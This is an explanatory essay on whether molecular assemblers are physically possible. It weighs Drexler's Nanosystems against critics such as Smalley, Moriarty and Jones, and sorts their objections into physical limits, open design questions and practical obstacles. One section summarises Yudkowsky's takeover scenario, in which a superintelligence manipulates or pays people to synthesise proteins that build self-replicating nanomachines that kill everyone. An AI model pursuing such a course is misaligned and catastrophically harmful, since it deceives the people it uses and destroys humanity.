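# Physical Limits and Practical Obstacles in Objections to Molecular Nanotechnology

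## What a molecular assembler would have to do

A molecular assembler is a proposed programmable machine, itself of molecular size, that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in position so that they bond at chosen places. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the idea in the 1980s, and critics have objected to it ever since. Some hold that physics or chemistry forbids such a machine, while others think it is just too hard to build. These objections are often made together, but they have different consequences. If a law of nature forbids the machine, no one can ever build it, whereas a lack of tools or knowledge is an obstacle only until someone acquires them. Judging either objection requires a little chemistry and an exact account of what the assembler is supposed to do.

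### Atoms and the forces between them

An atom consists of a heavy nucleus surrounded by a cloud of much lighter electrons. Most atoms are between 0.1 and 0.5 nanometres (nm) across, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. When two atoms share a pair of electrons, they form a covalent bond, which holds them at a definite distance from each other. In diamond, each carbon atom has four such bonds, all 0.154 nm long, which point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The bonds form an unbroken three-dimensional network that makes the crystal very stiff. Breaking one carbon–carbon bond takes roughly 3.6 electronvolts (eV), the usual unit of energy for events involving single atoms. The thermal energy that keeps atoms jostling at room temperature is about 0.026 eV, so it very rarely breaks such a bond.

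Weaker attractions act between atoms that share no electrons. The most general, the van der Waals attraction, pulls any two atoms together at close range. It is usually too weak to hold a single pair together against thermal motion, but it adds up over a surface, so two smooth parts a few thousand atoms across can stick together firmly. Similar weak forces fold proteins into shape, which is one reason proteins are much floppier than diamond.

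A chemical reaction replaces one set of bonds with another. Even when the new arrangement has lower energy, the atoms usually have to pass through a higher-energy arrangement to reach it. The extra energy this requires is called the energy barrier. For example, graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, but the barrier keeps diamond from turning into it. Some molecular fragments face almost no barrier. A radical, which is a fragment with an unpaired electron, will bond to many of the things it touches. This makes radicals attractive as building material for an assembler but troublesome in other settings.

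### Building by position

In ordinary synthesis, a chemist mixes molecules in a liquid or gas and lets them collide at random. The chemist chooses the temperature, solvent and catalyst, but these only indirectly influence which part of one molecule meets which part of another. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his popular book of 1986, Drexler (2006) gives the example of trying to replace one particular hydrogen atom on a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogens on its surface. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because nothing steers it to that hydrogen rather than the other ninety-nine.

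Mechanosynthesis would steer the reacting molecules mechanically. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, a report of experiments from 2026, defines it as a process in which the operator controls both the position and the orientation of the reacting species in three dimensions, and the reaction does not depend on heat, light or electronic excitation. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes the working cycle. A tool carrying one or a few atoms approaches the workpiece, usually in a very good vacuum. The atoms transfer to the workpiece, or the tool pulls atoms off it. The tool then withdraws, recharges, and returns for the next step.

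A molecular tool has to hold its load firmly enough to carry it but still release it at the right site, and the release is the difficult part. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), compares this to laying bricks without friction. The bricklayer has to glue a hand to each brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then tear the hand away. The brick stays in place only if the joint with the hand breaks before the joint with the wall. Much of the dispute over assemblers is about whether chemists can design tools that both hold and release their loads as required.

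Proponents now favour a larger system called a nanofactory, an enclosed device in which vast numbers of such machines work in parallel, making small parts and then joining them into bigger ones. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagines one that might sit on a desk, taking in electricity and simple hydrocarbons such as propane or acetylene, with some means of removing heat. It lists four capabilities needed to build one: mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly of the finished parts, parallel operation on an enormous scale, and software for designing machines in which every atom matters.

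Most of these designs call for "diamondoid" parts. In ordinary chemistry, diamondoids are a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the simplest being adamantane, which has ten carbon atoms. Proponents of assemblers use the word for any stiff solid with a dense network of strong bonds, including diamond, silicon carbide, carbon nanotubes and even sapphire. As titotal points out, a materials scientist would not recognise that second usage (sapphire is aluminium oxide and contains no carbon). The existence of adamantane is therefore no evidence that anyone can make a diamondoid gear. The engineering reason for wanting such materials is still reasonable. Heat shakes a stiff part less than a floppy one, and a machine that builds by position needs its tip to be in a known place.

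### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

The usual starting point is a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In the printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) said that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom", though he excepted chemically unstable arrangements. He sketched a series of ever smaller workshops, in which remote-controlled hands build ten sets of quarter-size copies of themselves and the copies do the same, but he had no design for a hand that could manipulate atoms. He saw that every stage would have to recover the precision lost in shrinking, and he called the programme "very long and very difficult". He also warned that a nut unscrewed from a tiny bolt would not fall off, because van der Waals attraction would hold it there.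 He joked that by the time his devices worked, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything without them.

Drexler addressed the chemistry that Feynman had left out. In a 1981 paper, quoted at length in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he argued that thermal vibrations in typical structures amount to a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a molecular arm could position a reactive tool accurately enough to choose where a bond forms. In his 1986 book for a general audience, he based the argument on biology. Ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, already follow coded instructions to join molecules in order. Drexler proposed that engineers would design new protein machines, use them to build machines of tougher material, and eventually build assemblers able to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", including more assemblers.

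That phrase invited attack, but some critics wrongly took Drexler to be promising a "universal assembler" that could make anything. Freitas and Merkle note that the term occurs in the book only as a section heading, and that Drexler wrote elsewhere in it that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Showing that an assembler could not make some stable molecule would therefore refute the heading, but would not show that assemblers are impossible.

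Drexler made the technical case first in his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The book starts with thermal motion, errors and energy loss, builds up to bearings, gears, computers and entire manufacturing systems, and ends with possible routes to making them. One of its designs, which no one has built, is a telescoping arm 100 nm long and 30 nm wide, with about four million atoms. Freitas and Merkle report Drexler's calculation that such an arm might direct a reactive fragment to the wrong site as rarely as once in 10¹⁵ operations.

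Drexler also changed his plan in *Nanosystems*. The assemblers he described in 1986 were free-standing machines that copied themselves. In his letter introducing the 2006 edition, he calls that approach needlessly complex and inefficient, and says desktop-scale systems would work better. He had dropped the tiny free-standing replicator because he considered it poor engineering, but he had not conceded that it was impossible to build.

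The book opens with a list of what its author takes to be physically possible and practically realisable. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, reprints it in full. The main entries are these:

- positioning of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nm, roughly two-thirds of the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond;
- more than a million operations per second by each device;
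- assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours;
- production systems that can double their own capital stock in the same time.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device placing a million atoms a second would need some 1.6 trillion years to place them all, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. At the mass Freitas and Merkle give for an arm with its supports, that many arms would weigh less than a gram, not counting everything needed to feed, power and cool them, so their bulk is no obstacle. But no laboratory will build five thousand trillion arms one by one. If each device or its products can make another, about 52 doublings would be enough, and at 10,000 seconds each they would take six days. The proposal's economic promise therefore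 depends at least as much on copying as on speed.

Few scientists have accepted these figures as forecasts, though errors in them have rarely been shown. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the calculations in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, it identified no specific technical flaw, and it concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) found that the mathematics "seems to work enough to be interesting", though performance might be lower than the book suggests, and counted only a handful of relevant experiments.

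### Five claims of different strength

People who argue about whether "molecular nanotechnology" is possible are often arguing about different things. The proposal consists of five claims, each of which requires something the earlier ones do not.

1. Position can direct single reactions. A tool can make or break a chosen bond at a chosen site.
2. Repeated operations of this kind can build three-dimensional covalent structures, with new atoms bonded on top of those already placed.
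3. A machine built in this way could build a copy of itself, given suitable materials, energy and instructions.
4. It could do so with the speed and range that *Nanosystems* claims: a million operations per second per device, kilograms in hours, and a wide choice of stiff products.
5. It could work outside a sealed, controlled space, in open air or water or a living body, on whatever raw materials it found there.

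An objection that defeats the first claim also defeats the rest. The chemist Richard Smalley challenged that claim in a public exchange with Drexler, arguing that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to control a reaction. Experimenters have since made some progress towards such control. Most recently, a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) that it had used positional control to add carbon to a silicon surface and remove silicon atoms from it.

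Objections to the later claims do much less damage to the earlier ones. If friction and heat forced every operation in a nanofactory to run a thousand times slower than Drexler calculated, claim 4 would fail, because the kilogram would take about four months to make and the 52 doublings would take more than sixteen years. But the machine would still copy itself, so claim 3 would stand. The physicist Philip Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that he thought molecular manufacturing feasible only with a limited range of materials. If he is right, the range in claim 4 may have to shrink, though perhaps not, since Drexler himself discusses only a limited range. The National Academies committee's doubts about speed and error rates also apply mainly to claim 4.

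Water and oxygen are a problem for claim 5 in particular, because a bare radical on a tool tip may survive in a vacuum but spoil at once in air. According to Freitas and Merkle, the smallest assembler in *Nanosystems*, with about a hundred moving parts and twenty million atoms, has an inert internal workspace for the reactive chemistry, so the radical would not have to survive in air. A machine could in principle keep this workspace sealed even if its exterior were exposed to air and water. Its walls and intakes would have to keep out water and oxygen, and the objection succeeds only if no design could do this.

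A machine could meet a later claim without meeting every earlier one. A slow machine that copied itself in pond water, for example, would satisfy claim 5 but not claim 4. Meeting the early claims also does not by itself show that the later ones can be met. Reliably placing one atom is some evidence that a person could place a thousand, but very weak evidence that the last of a finished machine's thousand parts would fit the other 999.

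### Why the question matters for AI

Assemblers also appear in arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In June 2022 the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, an essay with a scenario in which such a system emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and persuades or pays someone to mix the products in a beaker. The proteins form a first-stage nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and the elements of the air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment. If Smalley's argument is correct, those machines are impossible. titotal replies that the chemistry has proved so hard in practice that the plan looks unworkable. The scenario requires claims 3 and 5 together, machines that copy themselves in the open, which is more than the sealed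 factories that *Nanosystems* defends. Yudkowsky offers the scenario as a concrete example and a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so if diamondoid bacteria were proved impossible, his wider argument would have to rest on other routes.

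## How to tell a physical limit from a practical obstacle

Critics of assemblers often don't say whether they mean that no one could ever build one or only that no one can build one yet. Freitas and Merkle describe the standard objection as the claim that an assembler is "simply impossible", and then restate it as the claim that human engineers cannot build one. The second claim is weaker, because a better designer might be able to build what human engineers cannot.

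Objections to molecular nanotechnology can be divided into three groups. A physical limit follows from known law and holds for every design. A practical obstacle is a difficulty of cost, tools, knowledge, labour or time that a more able designer might overcome. Many of the serious objections to assemblers belong to a third group, open design questions. These objections concern how atoms behave, which no budget can change, but they rule out assemblers only if no design avoids the problem.

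titotal discusses a good example, a computer study of a molecular tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms down on diamond. In the simulations, a tool containing germanium left the pair behind in only one run out of five, and a silicon version never did. (A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.) Suppose the poor result is right. Money would not improve it, since it follows from the strength of the bonds in those two tools. But it has little bearing on the many other molecules a chemist might try. If one of them releases its load reliably, the difficulty was only one of finding it. If none does, the failures were instances of a physical limit that nobody had yet proved. With only two groups to choose from, anyone sorting this objection would have to guess.

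### Four questions to ask of an objection

Four questions help to place an objection. The table gives the typical answers for each group.

| | Physical limit | Open design question | Practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which designs does it cover? | All of them | Those examined so far | Those people can build or afford now |
| What does it rest on? | A law of nature | A law applied to particular designs | A record of failures, or a lack of tools, money or knowledge |
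| Does it yield a number? | A bound that no design can pass | A figure for the designs examined | At most a price or a number of years |
| Would it stand if the designer had unlimited skill and time? | Yes | Nobody knows yet | No |

Perpetual motion is the clearest case of a physical limit. A patent examiner can reject a new perpetual motion machine without studying its wheels and magnets. A machine that runs in a cycle returns to its starting state, so it ends with the same energy it began with. Since energy is conserved, it cannot have given out more than it took in. This argument doesn't depend on the machine's components, so it applies to every design, and it limits the surplus energy to exactly zero. Physics also sets a less drastic limit on heat engines, which can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat they take in into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and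 cold sides, measured from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvins, the limit is one half. Real engines convert less than this, and engineers can narrow the gap through better design and practice.

Before 1957, nobody had made an orbital rocket work. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, so people who objected that it would have nothing to push against in empty space were wrong about the physics. Had they been right, their objection would have ruled out every design. A better objection was that the fuel would weigh too much. To gain a speed Δv with exhaust leaving at speed v, a rocket's starting mass must be e^(Δv/v) times its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. With exhaust at 1 kilometre per second, roughly what gunpowder can produce, the factor is about 12,000, which is hopeless. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen,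 whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, the factor is 8.5.

The formula was a physical limit, but the objection based on it ruled out only some propellants. Whether anyone could design tanks and engines light enough to fit within the remaining 12% of the starting weight was an open design question. Paying for the work and learning to make reliable pumps and guidance systems were practical obstacles, and the Soviet Union had overcome them by the time it launched Sputnik in October 1957.

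### A harder case: "practically near-impossible"

Moriarty, of the University of Nottingham, moves single molecules with a scanning probe microscope, which uses a very fine tip to image a surface atom by atom and can also alter it. In 2004 and 2005 he debated mechanosynthesis by letter with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that thought a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. In a passage that titotal quotes, Moriarty called even the carbon-placing reaction described above "practically near-impossible" and asked how an operator could locate one tool relative to another.

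This looks like a practical obstacle. It concerns one proposed sequence of reactions and contains no number. It also draws on experience, as Moriarty had lost count of the experiments ruined because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. It is less clear whether unlimited skill would remove the difficulty, and he gave a stronger version of his view when a reader pressed him on this point.

The exchange took place in January and February 2005 on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, in the comments under the letters, which he had posted as a second instalment of *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*. It concerned a drawing in *Nanosystems* of two tools approaching the same carbon atom at right angles, one to loosen a hydrogen atom and the other to pull it off. Moriarty objected that real tips are too blunt to get that close together, and that even a tip with a radius of one nanometre would block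 the reaction. The reader, Hal Finney, replied that the drawing showed a mature technology, so Moriarty needed to say why suitable tips would be "forever impossible". Moriarty answered that the limits apply to any tip, made now or in thirty years. Atoms at a surface settle into low-energy arrangements, so a designer cannot simply choose a tip's shape.

This answer is as general as a physical limit and is based on physical law, but it still lacks the number needed to establish a limit. Moriarty did not calculate how sharp a tip a stable solid could form, or show that even the sharpest would be too blunt. The one-nanometre figure describes a particular sort of tip. Until someone does that calculation for tips in general, or designs a pair of tools that fit, the objection remains an open design question.

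Researchers have since answered Moriarty's question about locating the tools, at least on silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* describes an arrangement in which sharp tool molecules stand on a flat surface and the building takes place on the flat silicon end of a probe above them. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing microscope tip and produces an image of the probe's end, which shows the operator where the building site is. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reports that after one molecule had pulled a hydrogen atom from a chosen site, the experimenters found the same site again with a different molecule. That part of the objection was therefore a practical obstacle. Nobody has yet used the method to carry out the original reaction on diamond, so the rest of his doubt about that reaction stands.

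Moriarty seems to have meant "practically" seriously. GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) records his view that only a limited range of materials would work. With those materials, he expected very substantial engineering challenges but probably no barrier in principle. He considered silicon more promising than diamond because large, flat, nearly flawless areas of silicon are easier to prepare.

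### What it takes to show that a machine is possible

A machine is impossible if no design for it works. One working machine would refute a claim of impossibility, but a flaw in one proposal does not prove it. A proof must cover every design, including those nobody has thought of, so in practice it has to rest on a physical law. Showing that a machine is possible requires only one design that works. Short of building the machine, this means producing a design in which every part obeys known law and all the parts work together. A sketch in which nobody has found a mistake is not enough, because the problem may be in something the sketch leaves out.

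Drexler argues that machines are possible using a method he calls exploratory engineering, which he describes as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to what people will do and when. A review of his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab explains the method as a map with three regions: what people have already built, what the laws of physics rule out, and everything that engineers could build if they knew how and could afford it. A particle accelerator around the Earth's equator would belong in the third region.

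Szabo (1994) explains in *Theoretical Applied Science* that the method must start from mature, well-tested physics. This excludes wormholes, because the theory behind them is too new, and long-range weather forecasting, because it would need a scientific advance as well as better engineering. The designs should be simple and have wide safety margins. Szabo adds that a successful analysis shows that something can happen, not that it will.

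A designer builds in a margin by assuming the worst about whatever is uncertain. Suppose a rocket designer in 1903 had feared that the exhaust of burning hydrogen would be 10% slower than calculated. The weight factor would then rise from 8.5 to 10.7, which is worse but not hopeless, so the conclusion would still hold. Drexler also gave up performance for certainty. Eric Kidd, a software developer who worked through *Nanosystems*, noted in the discussion under Jones's first post on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* (2004) that the book's computers run on sliding mechanical rods. Drexler chose them because the approximations available in 1992 were too unreliable for designs that depended on electrochemistry.

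Margins protect a design only against errors in quantities the designer has thought to include, and they cannot make up for a step that does not exist. Kidd pointed out that *Nanosystems* assumes there are workable reactions for building stiff hydrocarbons by positional control, and that the book "collapses like a house of cards" without them.

Drexler's favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who argued in 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance system, but he was right. The comparison is a fair defence of the method but poor evidence for assemblers in particular. People remember Tsiolkovsky because his machine turned out to work. He also relied on steps that others had already demonstrated, since people had been firing rockets for centuries and chemists had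 long burned hydrogen in oxygen. But around the start of 2005 Moriarty wrote, in the comments on Jones's *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004), that nobody had yet demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step of the kind in Drexler's book. The recent experiments on silicon have reduced that difference but not removed it.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts most of Drexler's physics and objects to what Drexler concludes from it. In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), Hanson agrees that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond today's, and thinks that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. But an analysis of what physics allows gives almost no information about how soon anyone will get there. According to Hanson, it is consistent with technology growing at its current rate for a few more centuries until it reaches Drexler's limits, and also with growth slowing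 tenfold and continuing for millennia. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way since 1986, which left one to three centuries to go. (At a steady pace, his own percentages imply about 60 to 240 years.)

Hanson also objects that Drexler expects the change to be sudden, but argues for this only by pointing out that a finished nanofactory would work quickly. Hanson replies that jets can now circle the world in a day or two, but this hardly meant that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. His objections thus all concern practical obstacles, and they undermine any forecast that rests on the machine's physics alone without casting doubt on whether the machine is physically possible.

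### Who has to prove what

Supporters of assemblers often point out that nobody has found a serious error in *Nanosystems*, but how much this proves depends on how hard people have looked. Jones complained in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* that Drexler's followers took the lack of detailed criticism as evidence that the whole programme was feasible and even imminent. He thought most nanoscientists simply found the proposals too futuristic and too short of practical detail to be worth criticising. Moriarty believed that he and Jones were among very few physicists who had read the book. With so few qualified readers, the lack of reported errors is only weak evidence that the book is right, though it is some evidence that these two hostile readers found no obvious flaw in the physics.

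Critics and proponents also disagree about what follows when a critic finds a problem. Moriarty reported that when he questioned a particular reaction, Drexler answered that another could replace it. Phoenix gave a similar answer about surfaces that "reconstruct", meaning that their exposed atoms shift and bond to one another, spoiling the intended pattern. If one surface does this, he wrote, "just choose a different surface". Jones and Moriarty found such replies exasperating. Nearly all bare surfaces reconstruct, and each material ruled out leaves fewer to choose from.

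Each side has a point, because they are defending different claims. A critic who says that assemblers are impossible has to rule out every reaction, so "try another reaction" is a fair reply. But a proponent who uses that reply to argue that assemblers are possible is only promising to find a reaction later. As titotal similarly observes, it is very hard to prove that a technology will fail if it breaks no law of physics, but failing to prove it impossible does not make it inevitable.

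Having several alternatives helps less if they would all fail for the same reason. If a designer has five options, each with an even chance of working independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 97%. If all five work or fail together because they depend on the same doubtful fact about surfaces, the chance is still only 50%. Moriarty was in effect arguing that the options are closely linked, because the same few facts of surface chemistry affect every material and every tip. Phoenix assumed in his replies that they are largely independent. Nobody has settled this question by argument, and settling it may take a lot of chemistry.

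A design that depends on solving many problems at once can be unlikely to work even if each problem is probably soluble. If there are a hundred separate problems and each has a 99% chance of being soluble, the chance that all of them are is only about 37%. Finney took *Nanosystems* to offer a lower bound on what would be possible, but Moriarty replied that nobody could confidently predict any bound without working out the chemistry of each system. Drexler acknowledged how much work remained. Kidd quotes him as writing that it could absorb "researcher-centuries of effort", and when Jones told him that assemblers would be much harder to make than proponents admitted, Drexler answered that he had never pretended it would be easy.

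### What the 2006 review could and could not predict

The most careful official attempt to judge such systems is a chapter in the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules form ordered structures through their own random motion, was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The committee decided that it was feasible for materials and moderately complex devices. It then went beyond Congress's question and considered whether people could build complex systems with molecular precision.

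The committee saw a limit on simple self-assembly, which cannot correct errors. If each of N parts independently has a chance p of being wrong, the chance that the whole is right is (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 10,000 and there are 100,000 parts, that chance is about one in 22,000. Thermal motion sets a minimum error rate at a given temperature, so this objection rests on a physical law and gives a limit that can be calculated. But it applies only to simple self-assembly, and a process that sorts and checks parts as it goes can avoid the problem.

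The committee was optimistic about patterning surfaces. Experimenters had already used a probe tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, and the National Research Council concluded that there was "no fundamental physical barrier" to working at atomic dimensions. It estimated that industry might reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest features it could make kept halving every five years. Eight halvings would take the 90-nanometre features of 2006 down to 0.35 nanometres, about the width of an atom. The committee warned that actual progress would depend on many things nobody could predict.

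The committee was much more guarded about machines that build large objects by controlling single reactions. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but it would not treat his calculations as predictions, because they depended on assumptions that too few experiments had tested. It could not predict the range of reactions such machines could carry out, or the best research path towards them. It compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's, but also to studies of space elevators, which are cables that would reach into orbit and would need a carbon nanotube material nobody had made.

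The committee identified no physical limit that rules out assemblers. Their range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency are open design questions because they depend on designs that nobody had tested. The missing research path and the lack of tools are practical obstacles. The committee noted that large three-dimensional structures might be easy to make, but only with tools that did not yet exist, and that showing a structure to be stable "does not tell one how to build it". It recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations.

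Freitas and Merkle presented the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* as a direct response to the review. The document includes Moriarty's question about locating one tool relative to another almost word for word. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally* presented Moriarty's diamond project, which began in 2008, as the sort of experiment the committee had asked for.

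The list of challenges includes both kinds of difficulty. One entry calls for a microscope that can make a round trip of a micron and return to within 0.02–0.05 nanometres of its starting point. This is a practical obstacle, at least until someone shows that noise or heat makes it impossible. Another asks whether the small parts in proposed designs would hold their shape or rearrange themselves. This is an open design question, because many of them might rearrange. When Jones published a critical article in 2008, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that several of his points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". That is a reasonable description of the microscope problem, but applying it to the small parts assumes that their problem has a solution, and a challenge without one would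 be a showstopper.

Jones, who also drew up a list of six technical challenges, takes a position close to the committee's but less neutral. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he writes that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it and does not obviously break physical laws. But he adds that advances in nanoscale science have made some of its estimates out of date, and that many vital components remain "black boxes" whose function is stated but whose mechanism has not been worked out. He also thinks proponents badly underestimate how sticky surfaces and constant thermal jostling would affect machines scaled down from ordinary engineering. These are open design questions. His remaining doubts are practical. The proponents disagreed about how to begin, with Drexler favouring soft, protein-like machines and Freitas and Merkle preferring to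 start directly with diamond.

In the discussion below the post, Jones added that an engineer needs to know whether a technology is practical and viable, not whether it is theoretically possible. He would compare its benefits with those of the other technologies available by the time anyone could build it, perhaps many decades later, and he did not expect diamond-based nanotechnology to pass that test. His judgement depends on the cost of the work and who does it, so a designer who could do the same research far more cheaply might disagree.

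## What living cells prove about small self-copying machines

Living cells are full of working machines of molecular size, which refutes the claim that no such machine can exist. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), Jones called this Drexler's most compelling argument, but he thinks cells are evidence for a quite different kind of machine from the one Drexler wants to build.

### The argument from cells

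The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cells contain machines of molecular size.
2. At least one of them, the ribosome, builds to coded instructions.
3. Whole cells copy themselves.
4. Whatever exists is physically possible, so physics permits small programmable machines that copy themselves.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of molecular machines in living cells. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use as fuel, has a rotor that turns as protons flow past it, like a water wheel in a stream. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second.

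The ribosome reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time. Each triplet specifies one of about twenty amino acids, which the ribosome adds to a growing chain, and the finished chain folds into a protein. A chain of only 100 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰ sequences, so the ribosome is programmable. But as titotal has pointed out, it only joins amino acids together. Cells make bone and wood indirectly, using enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) that ribosomes have made.

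A whole cell can copy itself, although no ribosome can do so unaided. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful, and algae can double in less than a day on sunlight and simple nutrients.

Cells show that a small machine can copy itself in the open, using raw materials it finds there. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, lists five things that a runaway replicator would have to fit into a small package: a means of moving about, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with something to read them, a metabolism that turns random chemicals into feedstock, and fabrication equipment. A bacterium fits all five into a couple of micrometres. The fabricators in a nanofactory would have only the fabrication equipment and would be inert if unplugged.

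Drexler gave up on free-living replicators because he considered them poor engineering, not because physics rules them out. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about his work, says that even runaway replicators, popularly called "grey goo", are theoretically possible under the laws of physics.

### Objections that would also forbid bacteria

An objection to all molecular machines fails if it would also rule out bacteria. According to Freitas and Merkle, early critics held that thermal noise or quantum effects made molecular machines in general impossible. Bacteria live in warm water and are subject to both, so the objection is false in that form. Something as small as a bacterium can also hold the instructions for making itself. The DNA of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, or a little over a megabyte of information.

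Living cells don't refute narrower versions of these objections, such as the claim that heat would shake a particular arm too much for it to place a carbon atom on a particular site, because a bacterium has no such arm and doesn't do that job. To support the claim, a critic has to calculate how far the arm would move.

Later critics accepted that biological machines work but denied that people could build anything comparable. Freitas and Merkle quote Vogel, who wrote in 2001 that a man-made robot able to move through space, recognise a complex chemical environment and copy itself would "remain the fabric of dreams". Bacteria do all three, so the objection must depend on the robot being man-made. That makes it a claim about designers or their materials rather than about what small machines can do.

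Some critics also argued that engineers could not design in decades what took evolution most of a billion years. Freitas and Merkle reply that by the same reasoning a Boeing 747 should take 4.6 billion years. The time evolution took is indeed a poor guide to the time a designer needs, but this doesn't show that the designer would be quick. Jones (2009), in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, agreed that cells are "compelling existence proofs" of sophisticated devices at this scale, but judged that self-replication was still quite out of reach for any synthetic system, which is a practical obstacle rather than a physical limit.

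The argument from cells weakens as the proposed machine becomes less like a cell. Freitas and Merkle say it is unclear why proteins should be the only precise structures that a machine can build by positioning molecules. This is a fair reply to critics who say nothing else is possible, but it isn't evidence that a machine could build diamond. A ribosome makes every protein by repeating one kind of reaction, and leaves the folding to random motion in water. A machine building diamond would have to form bonds within a rigid network, using fragments that water would destroy. Ribosomes also don't support the performance figures in *Nanosystems*. In bacteria, a ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong, whereas Drexler calculated a million operations a second and far rarer errors.

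### Jones's case for soft machines

Jones thinks that cells work because their design suits the physics of their surroundings, and that Drexler's designs would not. In Physics World he describes three ways a tiny submarine in the bloodstream would differ from a full-sized one.

Viscosity would dominate the submarine's movement. The Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity, is around a million for a human swimmer and about 0.00003 for a swimming bacterium. When its motor stops, the bacterium coasts for less than the width of an atom. The submarine would also undergo constant Brownian motion, the random jostling of small objects by molecules of the surrounding liquid, and its parts would bend. Attraction between surfaces is so strong at this scale that the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

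Cells depend on the same effects. Their parts drift at random until matching surfaces meet and stick, so complicated structures assemble themselves. A motor protein such as kinesin also relies on random motion. Its loose foot jiggles until it reaches a binding site, and chemical fuel makes it much more likely to bind at the forward site than the backward one.

Softness also lets a material change shape in response to its surroundings, which a diamond rod would not do. Jones defines soft matter as material whose internal attractions are about as strong as thermal energy, so a slight change in conditions can rearrange it. One of his examples is a layer of acidic polymer chains attached by one end to a surface. The chains collapse into a dense film in acid, and when the acidity falls they become electrically charged and stretch out into the water. Many proteins change shape when a particular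 molecule binds to them, which switches their activity on or off, and cells use networks of these switches to process information.

Jones concludes that anyone who wants nanoscale machines should use soft materials and biological methods. According to *Right and wrong lessons from biology* (2006), an essay on his blog Soft Machines, Drexler expects engineers to outdo cells by using hard materials and mechanical engineering, while Jones thinks evolution has already optimised soft machines for the nanoscale. He wrote in Physics World that Drexler's approach was the least likely to deliver results, but he does not claim that hard machines are impossible. His view had changed little by 2014. GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014) records that he found it "completely unclear" how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, but could not rule it out on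 specific technical grounds.

His argument is strongest against machines that would swim in water, and he himself limits it to ordinary temperatures "in the presence of water". A sealed, evacuated factory would contain no liquid to cause drag or bombard the parts. The parts would still vibrate with heat and attract one another, so the problems of precision and sticking would remain. It is an open question whether a stiff design can work despite them.

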